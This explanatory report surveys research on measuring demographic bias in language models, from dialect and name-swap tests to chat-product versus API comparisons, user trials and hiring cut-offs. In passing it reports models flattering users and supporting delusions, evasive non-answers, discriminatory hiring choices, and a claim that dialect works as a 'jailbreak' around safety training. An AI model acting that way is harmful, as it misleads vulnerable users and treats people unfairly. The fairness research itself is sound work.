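A model may treat people who write in a dialect differently from people described as dialect speakers. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested this with 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and a standard German version of each passage. They presented ten models with a dialect writer and a standard German writer, either by showing the passages or by only stating how each person writes. The models then assigned adjectives to the writers or made a decision about them, such as which writer should visit a career-fair stall for psychiatrists and which should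 visit one for farmworkers.

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that every choice follows the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education when it saw the passages, so it made the stereotyped choice about 95 percent of the time. Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing the passages. In the decision task, the two methods differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming produced more bias in 88 percent of those. In the adjective task, they differed significantly in 44 of 60, and naming produced more bias in 70 percent of those. Bui and colleagues also tested standard German with random errors. It generally produced less bias than real dialect, so the models were not simply penalising faulty text.

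In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found a different pattern in English. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. The instruction either stated that the user was Black, White or Singaporean, or gave no personal details and was written in AAVE, Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard English. Qwen always gave a completion, but Gemma sometimes avoided the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt.

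| How the user addressed Gemma | Evasive replies to 2,219 prompts |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no personal details | 95 |
| AAVE | 116 |
| Singlish | 16 |
| "I'm Black Male" | 630 |
| "I'm White Male" or "I'm Singaporean Male" | 848 for the two together |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. The counts don't support this for AAVE, which drew slightly more evasive replies than plain standard English. The personal statement, which also mentioned a job as a sales executive, raised the number of evasive replies for every group, and most for Black users. Safety training may not be the main cause, since only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete a sentence were outright refusals.

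The two studies found opposite patterns in negative content. In German, naming the dialect usually produced more stereotypes than using it. In English, completions were slightly less negative for users who said they were Black or Singaporean than for those who said they were White, and slightly more negative for users of AAVE or Singlish than for users of standard English. The differences were at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. One explanation is that developers train models to be careful with explicit mentions of race but pay little attention to Bavarian. Bui and colleagues suggest something similar, but neither study tested it. The tasks also differ, because the German models judged other people while the English ones answered the user. Haq and Saldías wrote only one instruction per dialect, so their result may also depend on details such as the "Yo" that opens the AAVE version.

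### Replaying real chats under other names

All these prompts come from researchers, whereas log replay starts from real user messages. The most extensive fairness study of this kind is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, which covers six OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

1. The researchers take the first message of a stored chat, after removing personal information. They discard messages that reveal the user's name, gender or race.
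2. They insert a male or female name where ChatGPT would keep it, either in its memory of the user or in the user's custom instructions.
3. The model answers the message under each name. The researchers replace any name in the answers with a placeholder and analyse refusals separately.
4. A second model, GPT-4o, acts as a research assistant. It reads both answers without knowing which name produced which, and judges whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. It does this twice, with the order reversed.
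5. The researchers subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

The blinding in step 4 is essential. When the researchers told GPT-4o which group each answer belonged to, it labeled almost any difference harmful, even after they had swapped the groups.

Step 5 removes differences that arise by chance. Suppose a user asks for "ece" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time for everyone, 25 percent of pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and 25 percent the reverse, so the score is zero. If it chooses education for 50 percent of women and 5 percent of men, the score is

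0.50 × 0.95 − 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.45

The research assistant also sorted about a million messages by task. The researchers chose 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, across nine domains. These tasks covered about a third of the messages.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers had people judge about 50 pairs of answers to public prompts for each comparison. For gender, the model's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.86 and agreed with its direction in 90 percent of pairs. The figures were 0.67 and 74 percent for Black–White comparisons, and only 0.34 and 42 percent for Hispanic–White comparisons. The study's rates for racial stereotypes are therefore much less reliable than its rates for gender stereotypes.

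OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports a harmful stereotype rate of around 0.1 percent overall, and up to about 1 percent in some domains for older models. Requests to write a story produced the most harmful stereotypes. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality across 100,000 chats.

They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 selected tasks, the final models' stereotype rates were about a fifth of the earlier models' rates (a slope of 0.21, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.24). Part of this drop may reflect better answers. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o-mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about infants and a user named Anthony one about chromosomes. The final version answered 11 for both.

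These rates describe models from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI has kept the evaluation but changed it considerably. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, it used more than 600 fixed prompts, each following a greeting in which the user gives a male or female name. OpenAI chose prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown a lot of bias. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. This assumes the prompts stay ten times as difficult for every new model, but a newer model might do well on them and show bias on others. The test also covers only gender and no longer replays a sample of real chats, although OpenAI did use de-identified traffic to estimate how often GPT-5.5 produces disallowed content.

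### What a swapped name leaves out

Even a full replay changes only the name and keeps the message's original topic and style. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* acknowledges that if women and men ask different questions or phrase them differently, and the model responds worse to some of those questions or phrasings, the comparison will miss it. Using only the first message also excludes anything that builds up over a long conversation. The researchers had to discard messages that reveal gender or race, which would give a model the clearest signal.

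A stored name may be the weakest cue. ChatGPT's custom instructions put names in the system prompt, where Weeber and colleagues found that they had almost no effect. ChatGPT's own instructions weaken the cue further because they describe the user's profile as irrelevant to 99 percent of requests. The researchers also tried direct statements such as "I'm a woman" on 12 tasks. They report lower stereotype scores for these statements than for names, but their plot shows the opposite, with scores up to about 0.7 percent for statements and 0.25 percent for names. The rate of 0.1 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate for stored names in those models, but not for everything that could reveal a user's gender.

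Outsiders can reproduce part of the method. The paper includes the system messages needed to imitate custom instructions through OpenAI's API, but not those for the memory feature. Lack of access to private chats is a bigger obstacle. Researchers usually substitute WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of conversations from websites that offered free access to chatbots. When OpenAI's researchers mapped prompts by similarity, the public prompts overlapped considerably with those from ChatGPT users, while invented decision prompts about loans or housing formed a separate group.

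However, similar topics do not guarantee similar users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that the two collections may not represent how people use chatbots now. They are likely to miss people who only use a chatbot built into an app, or who would not discuss their health on a site that records conversations. Neither collection gives users' race or gender, so researchers can swap names in the messages but cannot compare how real users of different races or genders write. PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset, which Tonneau and colleagues used for conversation histories, include these details. But recruited participants wrote the messages, and PRISM focuses on conversations about values, so neither dataset shows what the same people would ask on an ordinary day.

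### Choosing cues and users for a test

Suppose the retail chain from the earlier examples also offers applicants a chat assistant that suggests an hourly wage to ask for. The table gives invented figures for Black users. The effect is the suggested wage minus the wage suggested for the same question without any cue.

| What the model receives | Share of Black users' chats (%) | Effect (cents per hour) | Contribution (cents) |
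|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Name only | 30 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Dialect only | 10 | −20 | −2.0 |
| Name and dialect | 10 | −30 | −3.0 |

The average loss is 5.6 cents, but a test that used only names would show a loss of 2 cents. Chats that contain dialect make up a fifth of the total and account for 5 of the 5.6 cents. To fill in the second column, the chain needs a sample of chats from users who have agreed to report their race. Without that sample, the chain should publish the result for each cue separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, because a single average would depend on guessed shares.

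Testing a second kind of cue will usually reveal more than testing a second list of names, since the three lists gave nearly identical results. For an assistant like this one, names and dialect are the obvious choices, and conversation histories matter if the product remembers earlier chats. Some groups need a cue other than a name. No name reliably signals that someone is non-binary, yet Weeber and colleagues found clear differences for non-binary users in six of eight tasks, mostly when the user stated their gender. Each cue also needs many examples, such as 50 conversations per group instead of five, and has to appear where the product would put it.

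The chain can include a separate request asking the model whether the user is Black, White or of unknown race, to check whether it detects a cue. This request should also follow prompts without cues, because Llama and OLMo2 classified nearly all such users as White. If the model rarely infers race from realistic names, researchers shouldn't replace them with more obvious ones just to get an effect, because the model would rarely infer race from real users' names either. Dialect can have an effect even when the model doesn't recognise it, as happened with OLMo2. Adding equally informal standard English and text with random errors would help separate the effect of dialect from that of style. Native speakers should write or at least check the dialect versions.

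Finally, the chain needs questions from each group as well as a shared set. If Black applicants ask more often about part-time work, and the assistant gives everyone poor advice on part-time wages, the result is disparate impact, which swapping cues cannot detect. Researchers can detect it by drawing a random sample of each group's own questions and having experts rate the answers without knowing who asked. Swapping cues within the same samples then tests for disparate treatment. Measuring how users respond to the assistant's advice requires trials with live users.

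## Testing the whole product with real users

Before recruiting users for a trial, a researcher has to decide which system the participants will use. Most fairness studies send requests straight to the model through a developer interface, or API. Job applicants and chatbot users instead deal with a product, where other software can alter the message before the model receives it and the answer before anyone reads it.

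### What the product adds

| Layer | What it does | How it could change a group difference |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | A company description could widen a gap, and an instruction to ignore the user's profile could narrow it |
| Memory | Supplies facts from earlier chats | The model may learn a user's group from a chat months ago |
| Retrieval | Adds web pages or company documents | Sources may be scarcer for questions in Spanish than in English |
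| Filters | Block or flag messages | A filter may mistake dialect for abuse |
| Routing | Chooses which model answers | If free accounts get a weaker model, groups that pay less often get worse answers |
| Screen design | Decides what people see first | A warning in English may not help someone who reads little English |
| Updates | Change any other layer, often without notice | A gap found in March may have gone by May |

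Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes several of these layers in its chatbot, Claude.ai. The system prompt includes instructions to be politically neutral, and questions about how to vote bring up a banner that links to a voter-information service. The model can also search the web, and two versions did so for 92 and 95 percent of test questions about the US midterm elections. A researcher who sends the same questions through the developer interface sees no banner and normally has to switch on web search.

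A layer changes a group difference only if it affects the groups unequally. If a filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of everyone's messages, the product gets worse for all users but no less fair. If it wrongly blocks 1 percent of messages in standard English and 5 percent in a dialect, it creates a gap of 4 percentage points that no test of the model alone would find.

### Developer interface or consumer product

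The choice of access route led to a public dispute in the autumn of 2026, after the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven chatbots and search tools answer voters' questions. Its founder, Gardner, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that the figure for Claude was one in three. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web.

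This test measured accuracy, not fairness. It came closest to comparing groups with four questions that the testers also asked in Spanish in three states. The chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer 32 percent of the time in Spanish and 14 percent in English. That gap could seriously disadvantage Spanish-speaking voters, but the access route matters here too, because a request that fails in a developer interface may not fail in the app.

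Testers have known for years that chatbots' websites do not always give the same answers as the developer interfaces to their models. People who had tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces noted this in a 2024 Las Vegas Sun article.

Sending the same questions through the developer interface and the chatbot at the same time can settle such a dispute. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this way on nine benchmarks, including 200 questions about stereotypes from BBQ. They submitted each question by both routes within seconds, and repeated this five times. On average, the models scored 3.4 points higher through the developer interface.

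| System | BBQ accuracy, developer interface (%) | BBQ accuracy, chat product (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 84.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2 | 91.3 |

The two OpenAI models swap ranks, although a 1.3-point lead on 200 questions may be chance. These figures measure accuracy, not gaps between groups. Because BBQ also penalises cautious answers, accuracy could drop 3 points without changing the difference between groups.

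Wang and colleagues had turned off memory, chat history and, where possible, web search, so the products' most visible features don't explain the difference between the app and the developer interface. They tried to reproduce the rest of the product by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly, but across five systems this reduced the average size of the difference only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Part of the difference may come from the models themselves, since companies don't reveal exactly which version answers in the app, but whatever the cause, an outsider can't rebuild the product from the developer interface.

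An outsider also cannot assume that the product is safer than the developer interface. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 long conversations with ChatGPT in which a simulated user drifted into delusion or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the developer interface as in the app. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app showed more harmful behaviour. One developer interface reversed its behaviour between two tests two months apart. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which tested support for a pseudo-scientific claim, also found differences in both directions. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the developer interface than in the chat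 product.

Some fairness findings are especially likely to depend on whether people use a model through a developer interface or a chat product. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked two older models 30 career questions, each from eight kinds of user. GPT-4 used significantly more cautious wording, such as "might" and "could", with younger men. The researchers used only developer interfaces and told the models to answer in 120 to 150 words with a fixed structure. Chat products have their own instructions about tone and length, which could remove or enlarge this difference.

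Checking whether a name gap differs between the routes takes a lot of data. If 5.8 percent of pairs are discordant, as in the GPT-3.5-turbo test, detecting a change of 1 percentage point with 80 percent power requires

7.84 × (0.058 + 0.058) / 0.01² ≈ 9,100 pairs by each route

Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the chat products. At that rate, 18,200 prompts would take about 15 days, during which a company might update its product. The product's terms of service may also forbid automated testing.

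The product's answers may also be noisier. When Wang and colleagues repeated a question, the two results disagreed 5.2 percent of the time in the chat products and 3.1 percent of the time through the developer interfaces. If all the discordant pairs came from this noise, a product test would need about 1.7 times as many pairs as a test through the developer interfaces. A company that builds or buys a product can avoid most of these obstacles by arranging access to a test copy.

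### Testing the hiring tool as configured

Even a hiring tool that uses no vendor's software has parts besides its model. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, argue that an employer should test the configured system, including its screening rules, prompts and the form of judgment it requests. They tested four open-weight models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. For each job, they started with a résumé that had exactly the required qualifications, then removed up to three of these or added up to three that the employer would prefer. They compared six forms of judgment: a yes-or-no shortlisting decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

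Scores changed most reliably when qualifications changed, and yes-or-no decisions changed least reliably. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered this to 59.5 and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time. The checklist caught missing requirements in 26 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the two comparative formats, the order of the résumés affected the result.

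Roy and colleagues also found the score that best separated each model's yes and no decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 but 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer who replaced the model and kept the old cut-off could therefore become much more or less selective without meaning to, which could change the callback gap.

For the name test, Roy and colleagues made 80 versions of each résumé, some with surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, and others with surnames from outside these groups. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting, and little or no bias in a parallel test with US surnames. Some individual scores were far apart. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, from the protected group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But Roy and colleagues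 picked out such cases afterwards and found others in the opposite direction. Among thousands of scores, a few large differences are likely by chance.

The shortlisting result is less reassuring because shortlisting decisions responded only weakly to qualifications. A model that shortlists an applicant with or without three required qualifications will probably do so under any name, so its callback gap will be close to zero even if it is biased. The null result for scores is stronger evidence because the scores changed when the résumé did. Neither result covers a tool that ranks applicants against each other.

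The retail chain should therefore repeat its test whenever the rating scale or the cut-off changes, and report both the callback gap and how often the tool detects a missing requirement.

### What happens when people use the model

When a product leaves the decision to the user, the outcome also depends on what the user tells the model and what they do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this in the randomised trial that Raman and colleagues later reanalysed. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.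 Doctors had drawn up the correct answers in advance.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use anything except these chatbots, and usually relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses in each of the four groups. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

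| Result (% of cases) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant listed one at the end | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chose the right course of action | Under 44.2 | Under 44.2 | Under 44.2 |

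The control group was better than the chatbot users at identifying conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which implies a rate of up to about 48 percent for the control group. It was no better or worse at choosing what to do.

The first three rows show where the chatbots' advantage disappeared. With GPT-4o, 29 points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation, and at least another 31 because participants left it out of their answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of these users added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

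Participants also had trouble recognising good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7 percent were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. The trial had real users, but they typed into a research chat window that lacked features of a commercial chatbot, such as banners and memory.

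### Turning the trial into a fairness test

Bean and colleagues measured an interaction gap, the difference between what a model achieves alone and what people achieve with it. A group gap is a difference between groups of people. An interaction gap can cause a group gap if some groups lose more in the interaction than others, as in this invented example.

| Correct answers (%, invented) | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
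|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| People without the product | 48 | 43 | 5 |
| People with the product | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The model does equally well on both groups' cases, so a matched-pair test might find no disparity. But the product raises accuracy by 12 points in group A and only 2 points in group B, which widens the gap between them from 5 points to 15. Without a control group, the whole 15-point gap would seem to come from the product.

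Bean and colleagues used stratified sampling to make each arm resemble the UK population. This makes the arms comparable, but leaves too few people in small groups to compare those groups. Each arm had about 325 participants, so a group that makes up 4 percent of the population would contribute about 13. They also provide a supplementary breakdown by sex, but the trial was too small to detect moderate differences. If half of an arm's 600 responses came from women, a difference between women and men would have to be about 11 percentage points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

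A trial designed to compare groups would recruit equal numbers from each and randomly assign people to the product or the control within each group. The quantity of interest is

added gap = (A with product − A without) − (B with product − B without)

The next table gives the total number of participants needed for 80 percent power, assuming two groups, one scenario per person and a success rate of about 50 percent.

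| Difference to detect | Gap between groups, both using the product | Added gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 780 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 78,400 |

Measuring the added gap takes four times as many people because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two. Giving each participant several scenarios reduces the number of people needed, but only somewhat, because answers from the same person are not independent. More participants cannot make up for too few scenarios. If group B struggles only with questions about pregnancy, a trial with one such scenario in ten provides little evidence of how large that problem is.

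Participants should write in their own words and language, on their own phones if that is how they would use the product. The researcher should keep the conversations, because they show which step produces a gap. If people in group B leave more symptoms out of their first messages, the product could ask more questions. If they receive the same advice but follow it less often, the wording or a lack of trust may be the reason.

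The retail chain could run such a trial on the assistant that suggests an hourly wage and measure the wage that applicants then ask for. But the trial could not detect the average loss of 5.6 cents in the earlier example, because if requested wages have a standard deviation of $2, finding an added gap of that size would take about 160,000 people. Prompting experiments are better for detecting small shifts in the advice, while the trial is useful for finding larger effects that prompting experiments cannot reveal, such as one group ignoring the advice altogether.

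### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have a second language model simulate the user. Unlike log replay, this lets the conversation continue after a new answer.

Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with simulated patients in 300 conversations. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, compared with under 34.5 percent for the real participants. They were also far too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

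The simulation did not even reliably show which scenarios were hard for people. In scenarios where simulated users were 10 points more accurate at choosing a course of action, real users were only 2 to 3 points more accurate on average. Simulated and real accuracy at identifying conditions showed no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were ten scenarios per model, but they do not support replacing people with simulations.

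Bean and colleagues did not compare simulated users by group, so their trial does not show whether a simulation would reproduce a group gap. There is reason to doubt that it would, because group gaps in a product come partly from differences in what people mention, how they phrase it and whether they follow advice, and these simulated patients varied very little. Telling the simulator to play a Black woman or an elderly man might add variation, but that variation could reflect the model's stereotype of the group, like the work histories that GPT invented in *The Silicon Ceiling*. A gap found with such users might come from the simulator, not the product.

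A researcher can check this with a modest sample of real conversations from each group. Suppose 60 percent of group A's first messages mention every important symptom, but only 45 percent of group B's do. A simulator that produces 52 percent for both groups gets the average right but misses the gap. Before anyone uses the simulator to estimate how a product treats the two groups, it should reproduce the 15-point difference on scenarios that the researcher did not use to adjust it.

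Simulated users are more useful when the comparison does not depend on their realism. Kirgis and colleagues used the same simulated user in the app and through the developer interface, so the user's instructions could not have caused the difference between the two. The retail chain could likewise run the same simulated user on each new version of its assistant, and recruit people again when the answers change noticeably.

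## Following scores through to decisions

A hiring tool, a credit model or a clinic's triage assistant may score one group slightly lower than another. That difference can have a small or large effect on who gets a job, a loan or an appointment, depending on how the scores are turned into decisions. A lender can approve everyone above a cut-off, however many people that is. A clinic with ten free appointments has to choose ten patients, so each patient's chance also depends on who else is waiting.

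### One score gap at three cut-offs

In this invented example, scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, and group B's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower than group A's. If the employer selects 5 percent of group A, the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above group A's average and 1.745 above group B's. Only 4.05 percent of group B score that high.

| Group A selected (%) | Group B selected (%) | Gap (points) | Impact ratio | Applicants per group needed to detect the gap |
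|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.0 | 4.0 | 0.92 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 7,500 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 14,000 |

The model and its scores are the same in every row, but the impact ratio, here group B's selection rate divided by group A's, drops below the four-fifths line of 0.8 once the employer is selective enough. This happens even as the gap in percentage points shrinks. Out of 1,000 applicants from group B, about 40 are rejected because of the lower scores at the loosest cut-off and about 4 at the strictest, but those 4 are more than a fifth of the 20 who would otherwise have succeeded. The last column assumes unpaired records and 80 percent power. Selective employers need the most data because so few people pass.

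Real cut-offs vary widely. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants passed in data from the hiring-assessment company pymetrics, which puts the cut-off near the middle of the applicant pool. Employers in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues contacted about 24 percent of applicants.

Two groups with the same average score can pass at different rates. Suppose group B's scores have the same average as group A's but a 10 percent smaller spread, perhaps because the model gives middling ratings to people whose schools and employers it doesn't know. A cutoff that passes half of group A also passes half of group B, but a cutoff that passes 5 percent of group A passes only 3.4 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.68.

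The cut-off also made a difference with real applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The district did not use the model. When only the top rating of 5 counted as a success, Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than White ones. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants succeeded more often. With a cut-off of 3, there was almost no difference, because about 95 percent of applicants scored at least a 3. The estimates are imprecise, so the reversal may be due to chance.

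Gaebler and colleagues also swapped names and other identity cues in the same applications, and the models generally rated the minority versions somewhat higher. This gave no reason to expect an advantage for White applicants at the cut-off of 4. Removing names and pronouns barely changed the impact ratios, so most of the difference between the real groups probably came from the rest of their applications.

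### When applicants compete for places

A matched-pair test changes one applicant's name and leaves the other applicants out. If the number of places is fixed, the result overstates how many places a fairer model would give the disadvantaged group.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply and the employer takes the 90 with the highest scores. With the same gap of 0.1 standard deviations, about 50 places go to group A and 40 to group B. Without the gap, each group would get 45, so group B would gain 5. The name swap gives a higher estimate. Changing one group B applicant's name to a group A name raises that person's chance from 4 to 5 percent, which over 1,000 applicants would be 10 more places. Group B's actual gain gets closer to the name-swap estimate as its share of the applicants shrinks.

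Ratings from 1 to 10 also complicate decisions because many applicants share a score. If 200 people are rated 7 or higher at the retail chain from the earlier examples, but the recruiters can make only 50 calls, they need another rule for choosing whom to phone, such as the date of application. That rule could favour one group even if the ratings don't.

Results also depend on whether the model has to choose a candidate. According to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models that could decline to choose between equally qualified software engineers selected White applicants more often than Black ones. The pattern was different when the same models had to choose.

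Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, test separately whether a sign of age, sex or disability shifts an applicant's score and whether it moves the applicant across a shortlist cut-off. They illustrate the method with 100 invented candidates and five jobs. Score shifts and shortlist changes stayed within the researchers' tolerance, but a measure of movement in the ranking and a measure of ranking quality gave borderline results. One of these results concerned the neutral résumés, to which the researchers had added no sign of group membership, so it can't be evidence of bias. Movement far below the cut-off doesn't change who is shortlisted, so an employer that uses the ranking only to draw up a shortlist should give most weight to movement across it.

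### Do bias scores predict who gets selected?

Researchers often summarise bias as the difference between two groups' average scores. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, checked whether this and three other measures predict gaps in selection. They used ten open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma.

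In the first task, the models scored résumés for four jobs. Each pool had eight candidates, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and the researchers selected the top one or two. In the second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries, with ten essays per group in each pool. The researchers simulated many rounds of selection and correlated each bias measure with the resulting gap in selection rates.

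| Bias measure | What it compares | Correlation with selection gap, résumés | Correlation with selection gap, essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | The groups' mean scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How much the two score distributions differ | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Earth mover's distance | How far scores would have to move to make the distributions match | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | How often members of one group outscore members of the other | 0.86 | 0.94 |

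The first three measures were practically useless for résumés but worked well for essays. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the scores were distributed. Essay scores were fairly balanced, whereas most résumé scores clustered at the high end, with a few extremely low ones that can shift a group's average without affecting who comes first.

Suppose three candidates from group A score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, and three from group B score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. The averages are 0.79 and 0.80, which suggests a tiny advantage for group B, but if there are two places, both go to group A. The rank-biserial correlation compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other. Group A wins six of the nine comparisons and loses three, so

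rank-biserial correlation = 6/9 − 3/9 = 0.33 in favour of group A

The choice of measure also affected which models looked fairest. For résumés, the first three measures often ranked more biased models as fairer, so an employer who chose a model by its average gap could have ended up with a more biased one.

The test used simulated selections, not recruiters' decisions. The rank-biserial correlation had an advantage because both it and the simulated selections depend only on the order of the scores. The correlation can also miss a gap at the top of the ranking. In the earlier example with equal averages and unequal spreads, it is zero, although the impact ratio is 0.68 when 5 percent of group A passes. The models are outdated, but the problem with averages could occur in any model that gives nearly everyone a high score. A researcher who knows the cut-off can avoid these problems by calculating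 selection rates at that cut-off.

Scores and decisions sometimes agree. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), the impact ratio fell below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons. In that hiring test, a Claude Sonnet model selected 50.0 percent of candidates with White men's names and 64.6 percent of those with Black women's names. The scores differed in the same direction. However, the test used only 24 invented profiles, and the four-fifths rule doesn't account for sampling error. If every applicant in two groups of 200 has a 5 percent chance of selection, the lower group's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher group's about 60 percent of the time.

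### When a system learns from its own decisions

A test with fixed inputs treats each decision as separate, so it cannot show how a system changes in response to its own results. A deployed system might change this way if the vendor retrains it on past hires or adds their job performance to its memory. The employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, so the system may never correct an early mistake about the people it rejects.

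Suppose 80 percent of people in every group would do well in a job, and the system stops recommending a group if at least two of its first five hires fail. The chance of this happening to a group is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.26

About one in four equally able groups would therefore lose all further opportunities, and the system would collect no new data about them.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and the University of Chicago studied this kind of learning with a game adapted from psychology. They told each model that it was a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents came from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw one job opening, such as lawyer, teacher, receptionist or janitor, and one applicant from each village. It recommended one applicant,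 then learned whether that person was a good fit and earned a point if so. The model knew only each applicant's village, and all applicants had the same 90 percent chance of success in every job.

The models soon began to give people from different villages different types of work. On a scale where 2 means each village is completely confined to its own type of job, human players scored 0.84. The models scored about 65 percent higher, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models tended to segregate the villages more. When five of the models chose without feedback, their choices showed almost no pattern, with scores between 0.03 and 0.23. The stereotypes therefore came from the game rather than from associations the models already had with the names.

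Segregation did not reduce the models' expected points, since any way of choosing would earn 36 on average, and the standard instructions did not mention fairness. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10 percent, the models tried more combinations and segregated the villages less. In a more realistic version, where each job had the success rate that GPT-4o considered plausible, from 6 to 87 percent, GPT-4o scored 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

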